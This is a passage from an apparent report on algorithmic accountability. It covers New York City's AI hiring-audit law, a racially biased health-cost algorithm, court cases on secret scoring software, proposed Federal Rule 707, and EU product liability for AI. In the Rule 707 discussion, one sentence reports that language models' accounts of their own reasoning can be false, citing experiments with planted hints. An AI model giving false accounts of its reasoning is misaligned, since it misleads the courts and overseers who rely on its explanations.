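### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker would, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

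The law applies only if the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, so an employer that published no audit may still have complied. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test, so two of them can use the same software and only one may have to publish an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

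An employer without a published report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, might not know about the law, or might have an audit that it prefers to keep private. An outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The students also didn't submit any applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers sent by email.

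The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Either the tools were mostly fair by this measure or employers published mostly favourable audits. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

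Wright and colleagues can't prove that the published results are good because employers hide bad ones, but employers have a reason to hide them. The largest fine for a year of violations would be about $547,500 (365 days at $1,500). The law relies on employers to publish their own results, but a low ratio may become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost the employer much more.

The law may still have changed some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City. That removes any bias from the software, but the people who replaced it may be more biased or less, and nobody has to audit them.

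### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry survey reports that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though not all such software falls under the law.

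In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28% could be if those people had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else. Both assumptions are probably wrong, but even the milder one leaves a lot of uncertainty about results that employers post on their websites as exact numbers.

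When there are too few real applicants, an auditor may use "test data" instead, and the city sets no standards for the quality of that data. About 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors invented the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random numbers don't favour any group, so these audits would give good results for almost any tool. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

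Real data can mislead as well, because auditors may combine the records of several employers. Suppose two companies use the same tool:

| | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Company B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Combined | 500 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

Company B contributed its records, so it may publish the combined ratio of 0.94. Its applicants would have no way to know that women there advanced less than half as often as men. Combining different jobs in an audit can hide a disparity in the same way. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

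Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Every low ratio was for a racial group or a combination of race and sex, not for sex alone. The 53% figure conflicts less than it seems to with the nine low ratios out of 386, because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios and so has many chances to include a low one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups, and the second study covered more audits over a longer period.

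The audits found possible signs of discrimination, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether a low ratio was due to luck, a difference in qualifications or a fault in the tool. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its tests, even where data on most applicants' sex or race was missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city checked

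In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

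Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. They work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. They also report that the department had taken the 32 companies from lists of published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Its review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and couldn't show how many others had failed to publish a required audit.

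For those employers, the department mostly waited for complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to see what happened to complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Better routing would help, but to complain, candidates would still have to know that a tool had assessed them and that the law covered it.

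The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because the department had done little to look for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more carefully and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints.

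The law itself appears unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's page for employers and job seekers, still listed the 2021 law and the original rule. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In its alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale, another law firm, expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. Stricter enforcement could increase the number of audits, but an employer can already obey the law with an audit that reveals very little.

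### The health care algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that produced such scores. It put Black patients at a disadvantage even though race was not one of its inputs.

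The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They had each patient's score, the information used to calculate it, the cost of the patient's care, and medical records that included diagnoses and test results. They also knew that the developer had built the algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost. They worked out what was wrong in three comparisons:

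1. At the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.
2. At the same score, Black and white patients went on to cost about the same. The algorithm was therefore doing what its developer had asked.
3. At the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, because they had less access to care.

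The developer had used cost as a stand-in for need, but the relationship between the two differed for Black and white patients. The algorithm rated a patient who had received less care as healthier than an equally ill patient who had received more. The researchers tested this explanation by training new models on the same data and changing only what the models predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions.

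Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the algorithm's disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The developer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. The developer and the researchers tried having the algorithm predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

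None of this required reading the algorithm's parameters, which might not have helped much, since they would have shown a reasonable way to predict costs. Black-box access would not have been enough either, because the algorithm didn't take race as an input, so an auditor couldn't submit the same patient twice with a different race. The researchers needed the medical records and the knowledge that the algorithm was designed to predict costs, which the developer could have disclosed in one sentence.

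An audit like New York's would have missed the problem, which was that the algorithm selected Black patients far less often than their illnesses warranted. Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected. Their selection rate was therefore higher than white patients', and their impact ratio would have been 1. The ratio for white patients would have been about 0.65, which would have suggested discrimination against them instead.

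### Why the health care audit worked better

Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records to compare the algorithm's scores with patients' actual needs. New York's auditors know who advanced but not who would have been good at the job, so they can't tell whether a low ratio reflects a biased tool or a real difference between the applicants. They also can't use a high ratio to rule out the kind of problem Obermeyer's team found.

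Hiring auditors would have trouble getting equally good evidence. A hospital has some record of how ill its patients are whether or not they join a programme, but an employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have worked. It could hire some of them at random, but Kim's objection about biased supervisors would still apply. Medical records can be biased in a similar way. If Black patients see doctors less often, some of their illnesses will go undiagnosed, so the real gap in health may have been larger than the measured one. But a blood test depends much less on anyone's opinion than a leadership rating does.

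The researchers also had a clear standard. The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, so two equally ill patients should have had the same score. People can argue about how to measure illness, but few would defend giving the help to healthier patients because their care had cost more. In hiring, people don't agree on what different groups' selection rates should be. New York avoided the question by setting no minimum ratio in its law, and the 0.8 threshold is at best a signal to investigate.

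The incentives also differed. Academic researchers benefit from finding and publishing a serious fault. The developer could fix this one by changing what the algorithm predicted, and could keep selling it. In New York, the employer or the software company chooses and pays the auditor, and a bad result mainly creates legal risk for the employer. Auditors there also face the pressure to be lenient that Casper and colleagues warned about.

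The comparison is limited because the health care audit is famous partly for having worked. Researchers rarely get as much data about a commercial algorithm as they had in this case, and nobody knows how many similar audits never happened because a company or hospital refused access. The audit is good evidence that outsiders can find discrimination, and even its cause, in a model they haven't read, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they will do so if they depend on companies to volunteer the data.

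Some of these conditions could be written into law. Gerchick and colleagues would give auditors more access to the tools and make employers submit every audit to the regulator before using a tool, which would make an unfavorable audit harder to hide. A regulator could also choose the auditors, require employers to disclose what a tool was trained to predict, and investigate low ratios that chance can't explain. Even then, auditors would lack good evidence about how rejected applicants would have performed. They could partly make up for this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which tests how a tool treats equally qualified people without data on job performance.

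## Whether courts can judge evidence from a model that nobody can explain

An auditor can study thousands of decisions together, but a criminal court has to decide about one defendant. If the prosecution relies on a program's output, the defence needs a way to show that the output is wrong. American courts have faced this problem several times when companies kept their methods secret. They have much less experience with models that would stay unreadable even if the company disclosed everything. A judge may have to either exclude such a model's output or accept accuracy tests in place of an explanation.

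### Three cases about secret calculations

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

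Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score whose formula was secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the questionnaire answers and criminal record that went into it. The trial judge had also had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. The court let judges keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores also had to carry written warnings:

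- The developer keeps secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies question whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.
- The developer designed it for decisions that prison authorities make after sentencing.

Checking the inputs would have helped Loomis if a clerk had given him someone else's conviction, but not if every entry was right and the formula gave one of them too much weight. According to an unsigned 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, partly because they don't indicate how serious the problems are. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin still doesn't know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 3. Justice Shirley Abrahamson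 agreed with the result but complained that the court itself didn't understand COMPAS well enough.

Teachers in Houston did better. Their school district used software from a company called SAS to score them on how much their students' test results had improved, and dismissed some teachers with low scores. SAS kept its equations and code secret, and the district didn't check the results. In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, because a typing error or a bug could get someone fired and the teachers had no meaningful way to find it. Even to fix a known mistake, the district would have had to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

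The judge didn't think SAS had to reveal its secrets. If the district's policy was incompatible with due process, the remedy would be to strike down the policy. The case never went to trial, and in October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while the scores remained unverifiable. It also paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to an unreadable model, because a court can stop an agency from using a model even if it can't make the model understandable.

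In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be given access to the code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked Corey Pickett, who was charged with murder, to DNA on items that police had found. TrueAllele works on samples that mix several people's DNA, and estimates how much better a sample fits the theory that the suspect contributed to it than the theory that he or she did not. Its developer had objected to the defence's terms for inspecting the code, which ran to about 170,000 lines and would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The court granted access under a protective order so that the defence could challenge the program's reliability before trial. Courts in some other states had refused such requests. But a defence expert who examined the code of a similar New York program had already found that it discarded some of the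 DNA data without alerting users.

All three disputes were about secrecy. People could probably read the COMPAS formula if the developer published it, and SAS could have published its equations. TrueAllele's code is very long, but programmers wrote each part for a purpose, so an expert can look for the part that handles faint DNA and check it. An expert couldn't do that with a large neural network, because its code doesn't contain the rule that training produced.

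### What a disclosure order would give the defence

Suppose a camera photographs a robber and the police use a neural network to compare the picture with a photograph of the defendant. The network reports a match, and the judge orders the network's owner to give the defence everything.

Reading the parameters would be useless, but an expert could use them to run a private copy of the network without revealing the defence's ideas to the company or the prosecution. The expert could also examine the network's internal activity, though earlier experiments showed that this can take a long time and may explain nothing.

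Letting the expert run tests would provide most of the same benefit. The expert could compare the robber's picture with photographs of 1,000 other men who look roughly like the defendant. If 40 of them scored higher than he did, the jury would have evidence about the actual photograph in the case, and could see that the match was weak without understanding the network.

Error rates are easier to explain to a jury, but they measure how the model performed on the pictures in a particular study. The defence would need to know whose faces the pictures showed, how clear they were, and what score counted as a match.

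It would also need ordinary records. Robert Thies, a lawyer who commented on the proposed federal rule for AI evidence, listed some of them: the version of the system, its settings, who ran it and when, and any changes to the output. The list appears in the agenda papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts. Without such records, a defence expert might spend weeks testing the wrong version.

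None of this would tell the defence why the network matched the two faces, but the prosecution wouldn't know either. After full disclosure, the remaining inequality would be financial, and a public defender with no budget for an expert or a computer would gain little from the order.

### How Rule 702 works, and what it leaves out

In American federal courts, Rule 702 makes the judge decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. The side that calls the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

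1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges assessing scientific evidence ask whether anyone has tested the method behind it, how often the method goes wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it. A model can do well on all of these even if nobody can read it.

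Courts have nevertheless faulted experts who couldn't explain their software, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules collected several examples. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal court rejected a valuation of eight patents partly because the expert couldn't explain how a tool had scored their importance. The court also rejected his work with a second tool, which he did understand, because he had given all its factors equal weight with no reason to think that some of them, such as the number of inventors, were related to a patent's value.

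In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to check a damages calculation, and couldn't remember what he had typed. The New York court tried a single prompt several times and got a different value each time. By contrast, a federal court accepted an engineer's opinion in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) because he had used ChatGPT only to confirm conclusions he had already reached.

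If nobody calls an expert, a police officer who ran the face-matching program without knowing how it works might tell the jury that it found a match. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply, because the officer isn't giving an expert opinion. The officer does have to authenticate the result by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that the result is what the officer claims. That standard is low, and an authenticated result can still be wrong.

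The hearsay rule doesn't help courts test a model's output. It normally keeps out statements by people whom the other side can't cross-examine. Nobody can cross-examine a machine either, but the rule covers only people's statements. The constitutional right to confront witnesses has a similar limit. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate this right if an expert repeats an absent laboratory analyst's testimonial statements to the jury. But American courts have generally held that a machine's output isn't a witness's statement.

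Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to any machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. It would not cover a dashcam video. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, gave the example of Cellebrite, which extracts data from phones. Making a plain copy of a phone may not require an expert's skill, but analysing the messages to infer who knows whom does.

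The rule wouldn't have helped Loomis even in federal court, because the federal evidence rules mostly don't apply at sentencing. They also don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue an arrest warrant, and a false face match can do a lot of harm at that point.

### The dispute over Rule 707

The committee counted 59 written comments on the proposal. Three supported it as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Justice Department, one of the opponents, called the rule premature because there were only a handful of real examples, and feared that vague wording would cause disputes over routine digital evidence. It also thought that parties might need two experts, one to vouch for the AI and another to draw conclusions from its output. A ruling against a tool in one case could affect many later ones, so lawyers might choose strategically where to challenge it.

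The department added that judges could already keep out unreliable AI evidence. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's papers, replied that the existing rules don't give them a good way to do so. Rule 403, for example, lets a judge exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. But several appeals courts have held that judges must assume the evidence is true when they estimate that value. A judge following those decisions would treat a doubtful face match as strong evidence. Capra's argument about the law is stronger than the department's, though it doesn't show how often prosecutors use this gap in the rules.

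Owens testified that courts already judge such evidence. She said police and other witnesses were introducing results from analytical tools that they hadn't tested and couldn't explain. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) agreed, and wanted the rule to require an expert every time. It argued that a document can't be questioned, and that the documents about a tool often come from the company that sells it.

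The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers feared that prosecutors would take Rule 707 as an invitation to leave experts out, and it asked for a right to obtain information about the system. Capra answered that parties can already leave experts out and that the rule would make this harder. That is correct, but lawyers may still get the idea from a rule that describes how to do without an expert.

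The committee moved partway towards the critics' position in May 2026. The revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) covers only artificial intelligence and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

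The committee decided on 7 May not to publish this draft for comment yet. The Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal procedural rules, sent the proposal back for more study at its 3–4 June meeting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Technical experts and trial lawyers were to discuss the proposal at a conference on 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*.

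The project has not regained momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving it, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Even a draft published in the summer of 2026 could not have taken effect before December 2028. The Canadian province of Ontario may move sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported in early November that the province expected to have the text of its draft rules for civil cases that month.

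### Whether tests can replace an explanation

Legal scholars disagree about whether a judge can find an unreadable model reliable. In a 2024 article, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that *Daubert* requires judges to assess the method and not just the result, so a judge should exclude a neural network's match if nobody can trace how the network got to it from the evidence. In a 2025 article, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney think good independent testing should be enough. They borrow a question from a well-known AI textbook: would you rather board an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights but has no explanation?

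Feigenson and Carney concede that no tests of generative AI models were yet good enough to satisfy *Daubert*, partly because companies kept their code private and outsiders couldn't test it. Secrecy can therefore prevent courts from getting either an explanation of the model or the test results that could substitute for one.

Under the committee's explanatory note to the revised rule, Furman reports, a judge should usually exclude output from a process that nobody can explain. But the side offering it can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. This exception could easily become the normal route for large networks, since nobody can explain the process and most sellers can produce some kind of study. Much then depends on whether the study resembles the case, and the committee tells judges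 to consider whether anyone has validated the process in "circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand."

In the robbery case, suppose the network's seller tested it on 10,000 pairs of daylight photographs of different people, and it wrongly reported a match for ten pairs, a false match rate of 0.1%. The robber's picture came from a camera above a door at night. The study included no pictures like it, so that rate may not apply.

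Suppose also that 20 people had a key to the building, that each was equally likely to be the robber before anyone ran the network, and that the network recognises the real robber 90% of the time. If *f* is the false match rate, the chance that a matched defendant is the robber is

(1/20 × 0.9) ÷ (1/20 × 0.9 + 19/20 × *f*)

| What the tests found | False match rate | Chance that the defendant is the robber |
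|---|---|---|
| 10 false matches in 10,000 daylight pairs | 0.1% | 98% |
| No false matches in 200 night-time pairs | Up to about 1.5% | As low as 76% |
| 10 false matches in 200 night-time pairs | 5% | 49% |

Based on the seller's daylight study, a prosecutor could call the defendant almost certainly guilty. But if the true rate at night is 5%, he is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. The jury can't tell from the study which is right, however many daylight pairs it included.

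As in the search for a lender's rare fault, a small test without errors isn't enough. If the model gets all 200 night-time pairs right, a false match rate above 1.5% is unlikely, but it would have to get about 3,000 pairs right to make a rate above 0.1% unlikely.

A defence lawyer could expose the problem by asking the person who ran the study, "How many of your pictures were taken at night?" Neither would have to understand the network. Under Rule 702 or the proposed Rule 707, the prosecution would have to prove that the tool is reliable for this kind of picture, so the lack of night-time tests should count against it.

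Judges don't always require the published tests of a program to closely match the case. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a program called STRmix linked the defendant to a gun. The gun carried DNA from three people, and his share was about 7%. A presidential advisory council had concluded in 2016 that the published tests supported using such programs on three-person mixtures only if the minor contributor had supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The trial judge excluded the evidence. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2021 because scientists had tested and reviewed the software and many laboratories used it.

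Cross-examining a tester works less well if nobody has thought of the relevant difference. Jurs and DeVito describe a system that learned to recognise pictures of horses by relying on a copyright tag that appeared only in those pictures. A study using more pictures from the same collection would have found a very low error rate, and the person who ran it could have answered every question honestly without revealing the fault. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk had a similar problem. In such cases, someone has to look at what the model is using.

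The person who tested the network also can't answer questions about the particular match, and can only report how often the network is right. If the robber has a scar on his cheek and the defendant doesn't, a lawyer can ask a human examiner why this didn't rule the defendant out. The examiner may have a good answer or may admit to having missed the scar.

Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested Rule 707, has pointed out that some AI systems can answer questions themselves. But a language model's account of its own reasoning can be false, as the experiments with planted hints showed. When the court in *Weber* asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, Copilot replied that experts should always verify them. The advice was sensible but gave no information about the calculation in the case.

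An expert with permission to run the network could test how much the scar affected the score by editing it out of the robber's picture and running the comparison again. If the score barely changed, the network had given the scar almost no weight, and the jury could decide what to make of that. This may be better evidence than an examiner's answer about the scar, which could be a rationalisation. But the defence would still have to notice the scar and be able to use the network.

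Validation studies can therefore support a decision to admit a network's output if they cover cases like the one in court and the defence can run its own tests on the actual evidence. The revised draft of Rule 707 tells judges to consider both points but doesn't require either. It also suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. A juror who heeds that warning still won't know whether the chance of a false match is one in a thousand or one in twenty, and the *Loomis* warnings had the same weakness. If nobody has tested the network on night-time pictures, the judge can exclude the match until somebody does.

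## Whether liability can compensate and deter without an explanation

A criminal court can exclude a model's output if nobody has tested the model properly, but a civil court has to decide who bears the cost of harm that has already happened. Supporters of strict liability think that a court can decide who pays without anyone explaining the model, and that companies will be more careful if they expect to pay. New EU rules on defective products make it plausible that courts can do this for physical injuries, but there is less evidence that liability makes companies more careful.

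### Blame and compensation

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that deciding who is to blame for harm from an AI system doesn't settle who has to compensate the victim, or vice versa. An employer may have to pay for a crash caused by a driver it trained well, and a reckless company that happens to hurt nobody owes no compensation.

Suppose a woman with diabetes wears an insulin pump. A machine-learning model reads her blood sugar every few minutes and sets the dose. One night the pump gives her too much insulin, and she faints on the stairs and breaks her hip.

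To blame the manufacturer, we need to know what it did and what it could have known. If it never tested the pump on people who exercise in the evening, as she does, its records may show this, and nobody has to understand the model's parameters. If it tested the pump thoroughly and the model failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame. Opacity matters most between these extremes, when the manufacturer says no reasonable test would have found the fault and nobody understands the fault well enough to dispute this.

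Compensation requires only that she was harmed, that the pump caused it, and that some rule makes the manufacturer pay. The two main kinds of liability differ in how much they ask about blame:

| | Negligence | Strict liability for products |
|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | The manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | The pump was defective, and the defect caused her injury |
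| What opacity makes difficult | Showing that more care would have prevented the injury | Showing that the model, and not something else, was at fault |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss if the accident happens, and *P* is the chance of the accident (or, if the precaution would only reduce that chance, the size of the reduction). If extra testing costs 200,000 euros and would make a 50-million-euro accident one percentage point less likely, *P* × *L* is 500,000 euros, so the manufacturer should do the testing. But the injured woman would have to estimate *P* without knowing what was wrong with the model. Under strict liability, the manufacturer has to make this estimate instead of her, when it decides how much testing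 is worth paying for.

### An injury claim under the new EU rules

European manufacturers have been liable without fault for defective products since the 1980s, but injured people often struggled to prove a defect, and it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, including AI systems that run on a remote server.

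The injured person must normally prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In five situations, however, the court applies a rebuttable presumption, taking a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
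| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence when required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

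The woman's claim might go like this:

1. She sues the pump's manufacturer. If another company supplied the model as a component, she can sue that company too, and each may have to pay the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer.
2. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the hospital's record of her blood sugar. The court then orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can require the manufacturer to present this evidence in a form that people can easily understand, so thousands of pages of parameters need not be enough.
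3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It does the same if the law required the pump to keep a log and it couldn't.
4. Suppose the manufacturer hands over a log, which shows that the pump delivered ten times the dose on its display. This is an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes a defect. Low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so it presumes the causal link as well.
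5. Now suppose the log shows a dose that was high but within the permitted range. Her expert examines everything the manufacturer disclosed and can't tell whether the model made a mistake or responded properly to a bad sensor reading. She argues that proof is excessively difficult.
6. If the court agrees, she has to show only that a defect is likely. If the cause is also too difficult to prove, she has to show only that it is likely too.

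The fifth step could have required a claimant to understand the model in order to show why it was so hard to understand. The recitals of the European Union's directive, which explain its purpose, prevent this. A claimant must give arguments for the difficulty but doesn't have to prove it, describe the AI system's characteristics or explain how they make the case harder. The manufacturer can still dispute that the case is so difficult.

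### What "likely" still requires

She could show that the pump was a likely cause by comparing it with others. Suppose that each year 20 in 100,000 users of this pump have a severe overnight fall in blood sugar, compared with 8 in 100,000 similar people whose pumps use a simpler program. The share of cases due to the extra risk is

(20 − 8) ÷ 20 = 60%

So if nothing else distinguishes her case, there is a 60% chance that the extra risk explains it. That could be too low under national rules that demand a high degree of probability, but it may be enough for "likely", which the directive doesn't define as a percentage. If the rates were 10 and 8, the chance would be only 20%, and she would probably lose without other evidence.

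She also has to show that a defect is likely, and the directive says that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Her expert could rerun the model on that night's readings. If a tiny change in one reading doubled the dose, the court might conclude that the pump was probably unsafe, even though nobody could explain the jump.

If she succeeds, the manufacturer can still win by showing that the sensor had slipped or that the dose was right for her. But it can't rebut the presumption just by saying that nobody knows why the model chose that dose.

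If the skin cancer model, which has 94% accuracy, missed a patient's tumour, the patient would have a harder case. Even a good diagnostic model misses some tumours, so one miss is weak evidence of a defect. The patient would also need to show, for example, that the model misses tumours far more often on dark skin than on light skin.

The manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. But a defect can be discovered without being explained, so the manufacturer can't establish this defence just by showing that nobody can read the model. If simulating 10,000 nights would have revealed the overdoses, the defect was discoverable. The defence is stronger for a fault that appears once in ten million nights. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should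 remain liable for the harm, so courts will have to decide how far the defence extends.

The manufacturer can't escape by showing that a later software update introduced the fault, as long as the software was within its control.

### Harms and countries that the directive doesn't reach

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so a refused borrower, a rejected job applicant and a family wrongly denied a housing benefit would have to use other laws.

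In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped some of them. It covered fault-based claims, including claims for discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. Business groups had also objected to adding more rules to the AI Act and the new product liability rules.

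Other European law already shifts the burden of proof in some discrimination cases. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. A woman can benefit from this rule only if she has pay figures for a fairly large group of employees.

EU countries had to write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its law and ten other countries had published drafts. People generally can't sue a private company under a directive itself, so in a country that misses the deadline, the woman with the pump would depend on whether judges could interpret existing law to match the directive.

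The drafts also differ, although the directive is meant to ensure the same level of protection everywhere. Sweden's draft requires claimants to seek disclosure before they can rely on excessive difficulty, but Finland's does not. Finland would still not allow the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Sweden and Germany would keep it.

A claimant who relies on excessive difficulty of proof must still show that a defect is likely, and according to the recitals, the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof. Jones Day, a law firm, therefore overstates the change when it warns businesses that makers of complex products will have to prove their products safe without the claimant first proving a defect.

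### UnitedHealth and the promise of a physician

American plaintiffs have tried to get around opacity by choosing claims that don't depend on how the model works. One example is the dispute over nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses to estimate how many days of nursing care a patient should need, based on a comparison with about six million other patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

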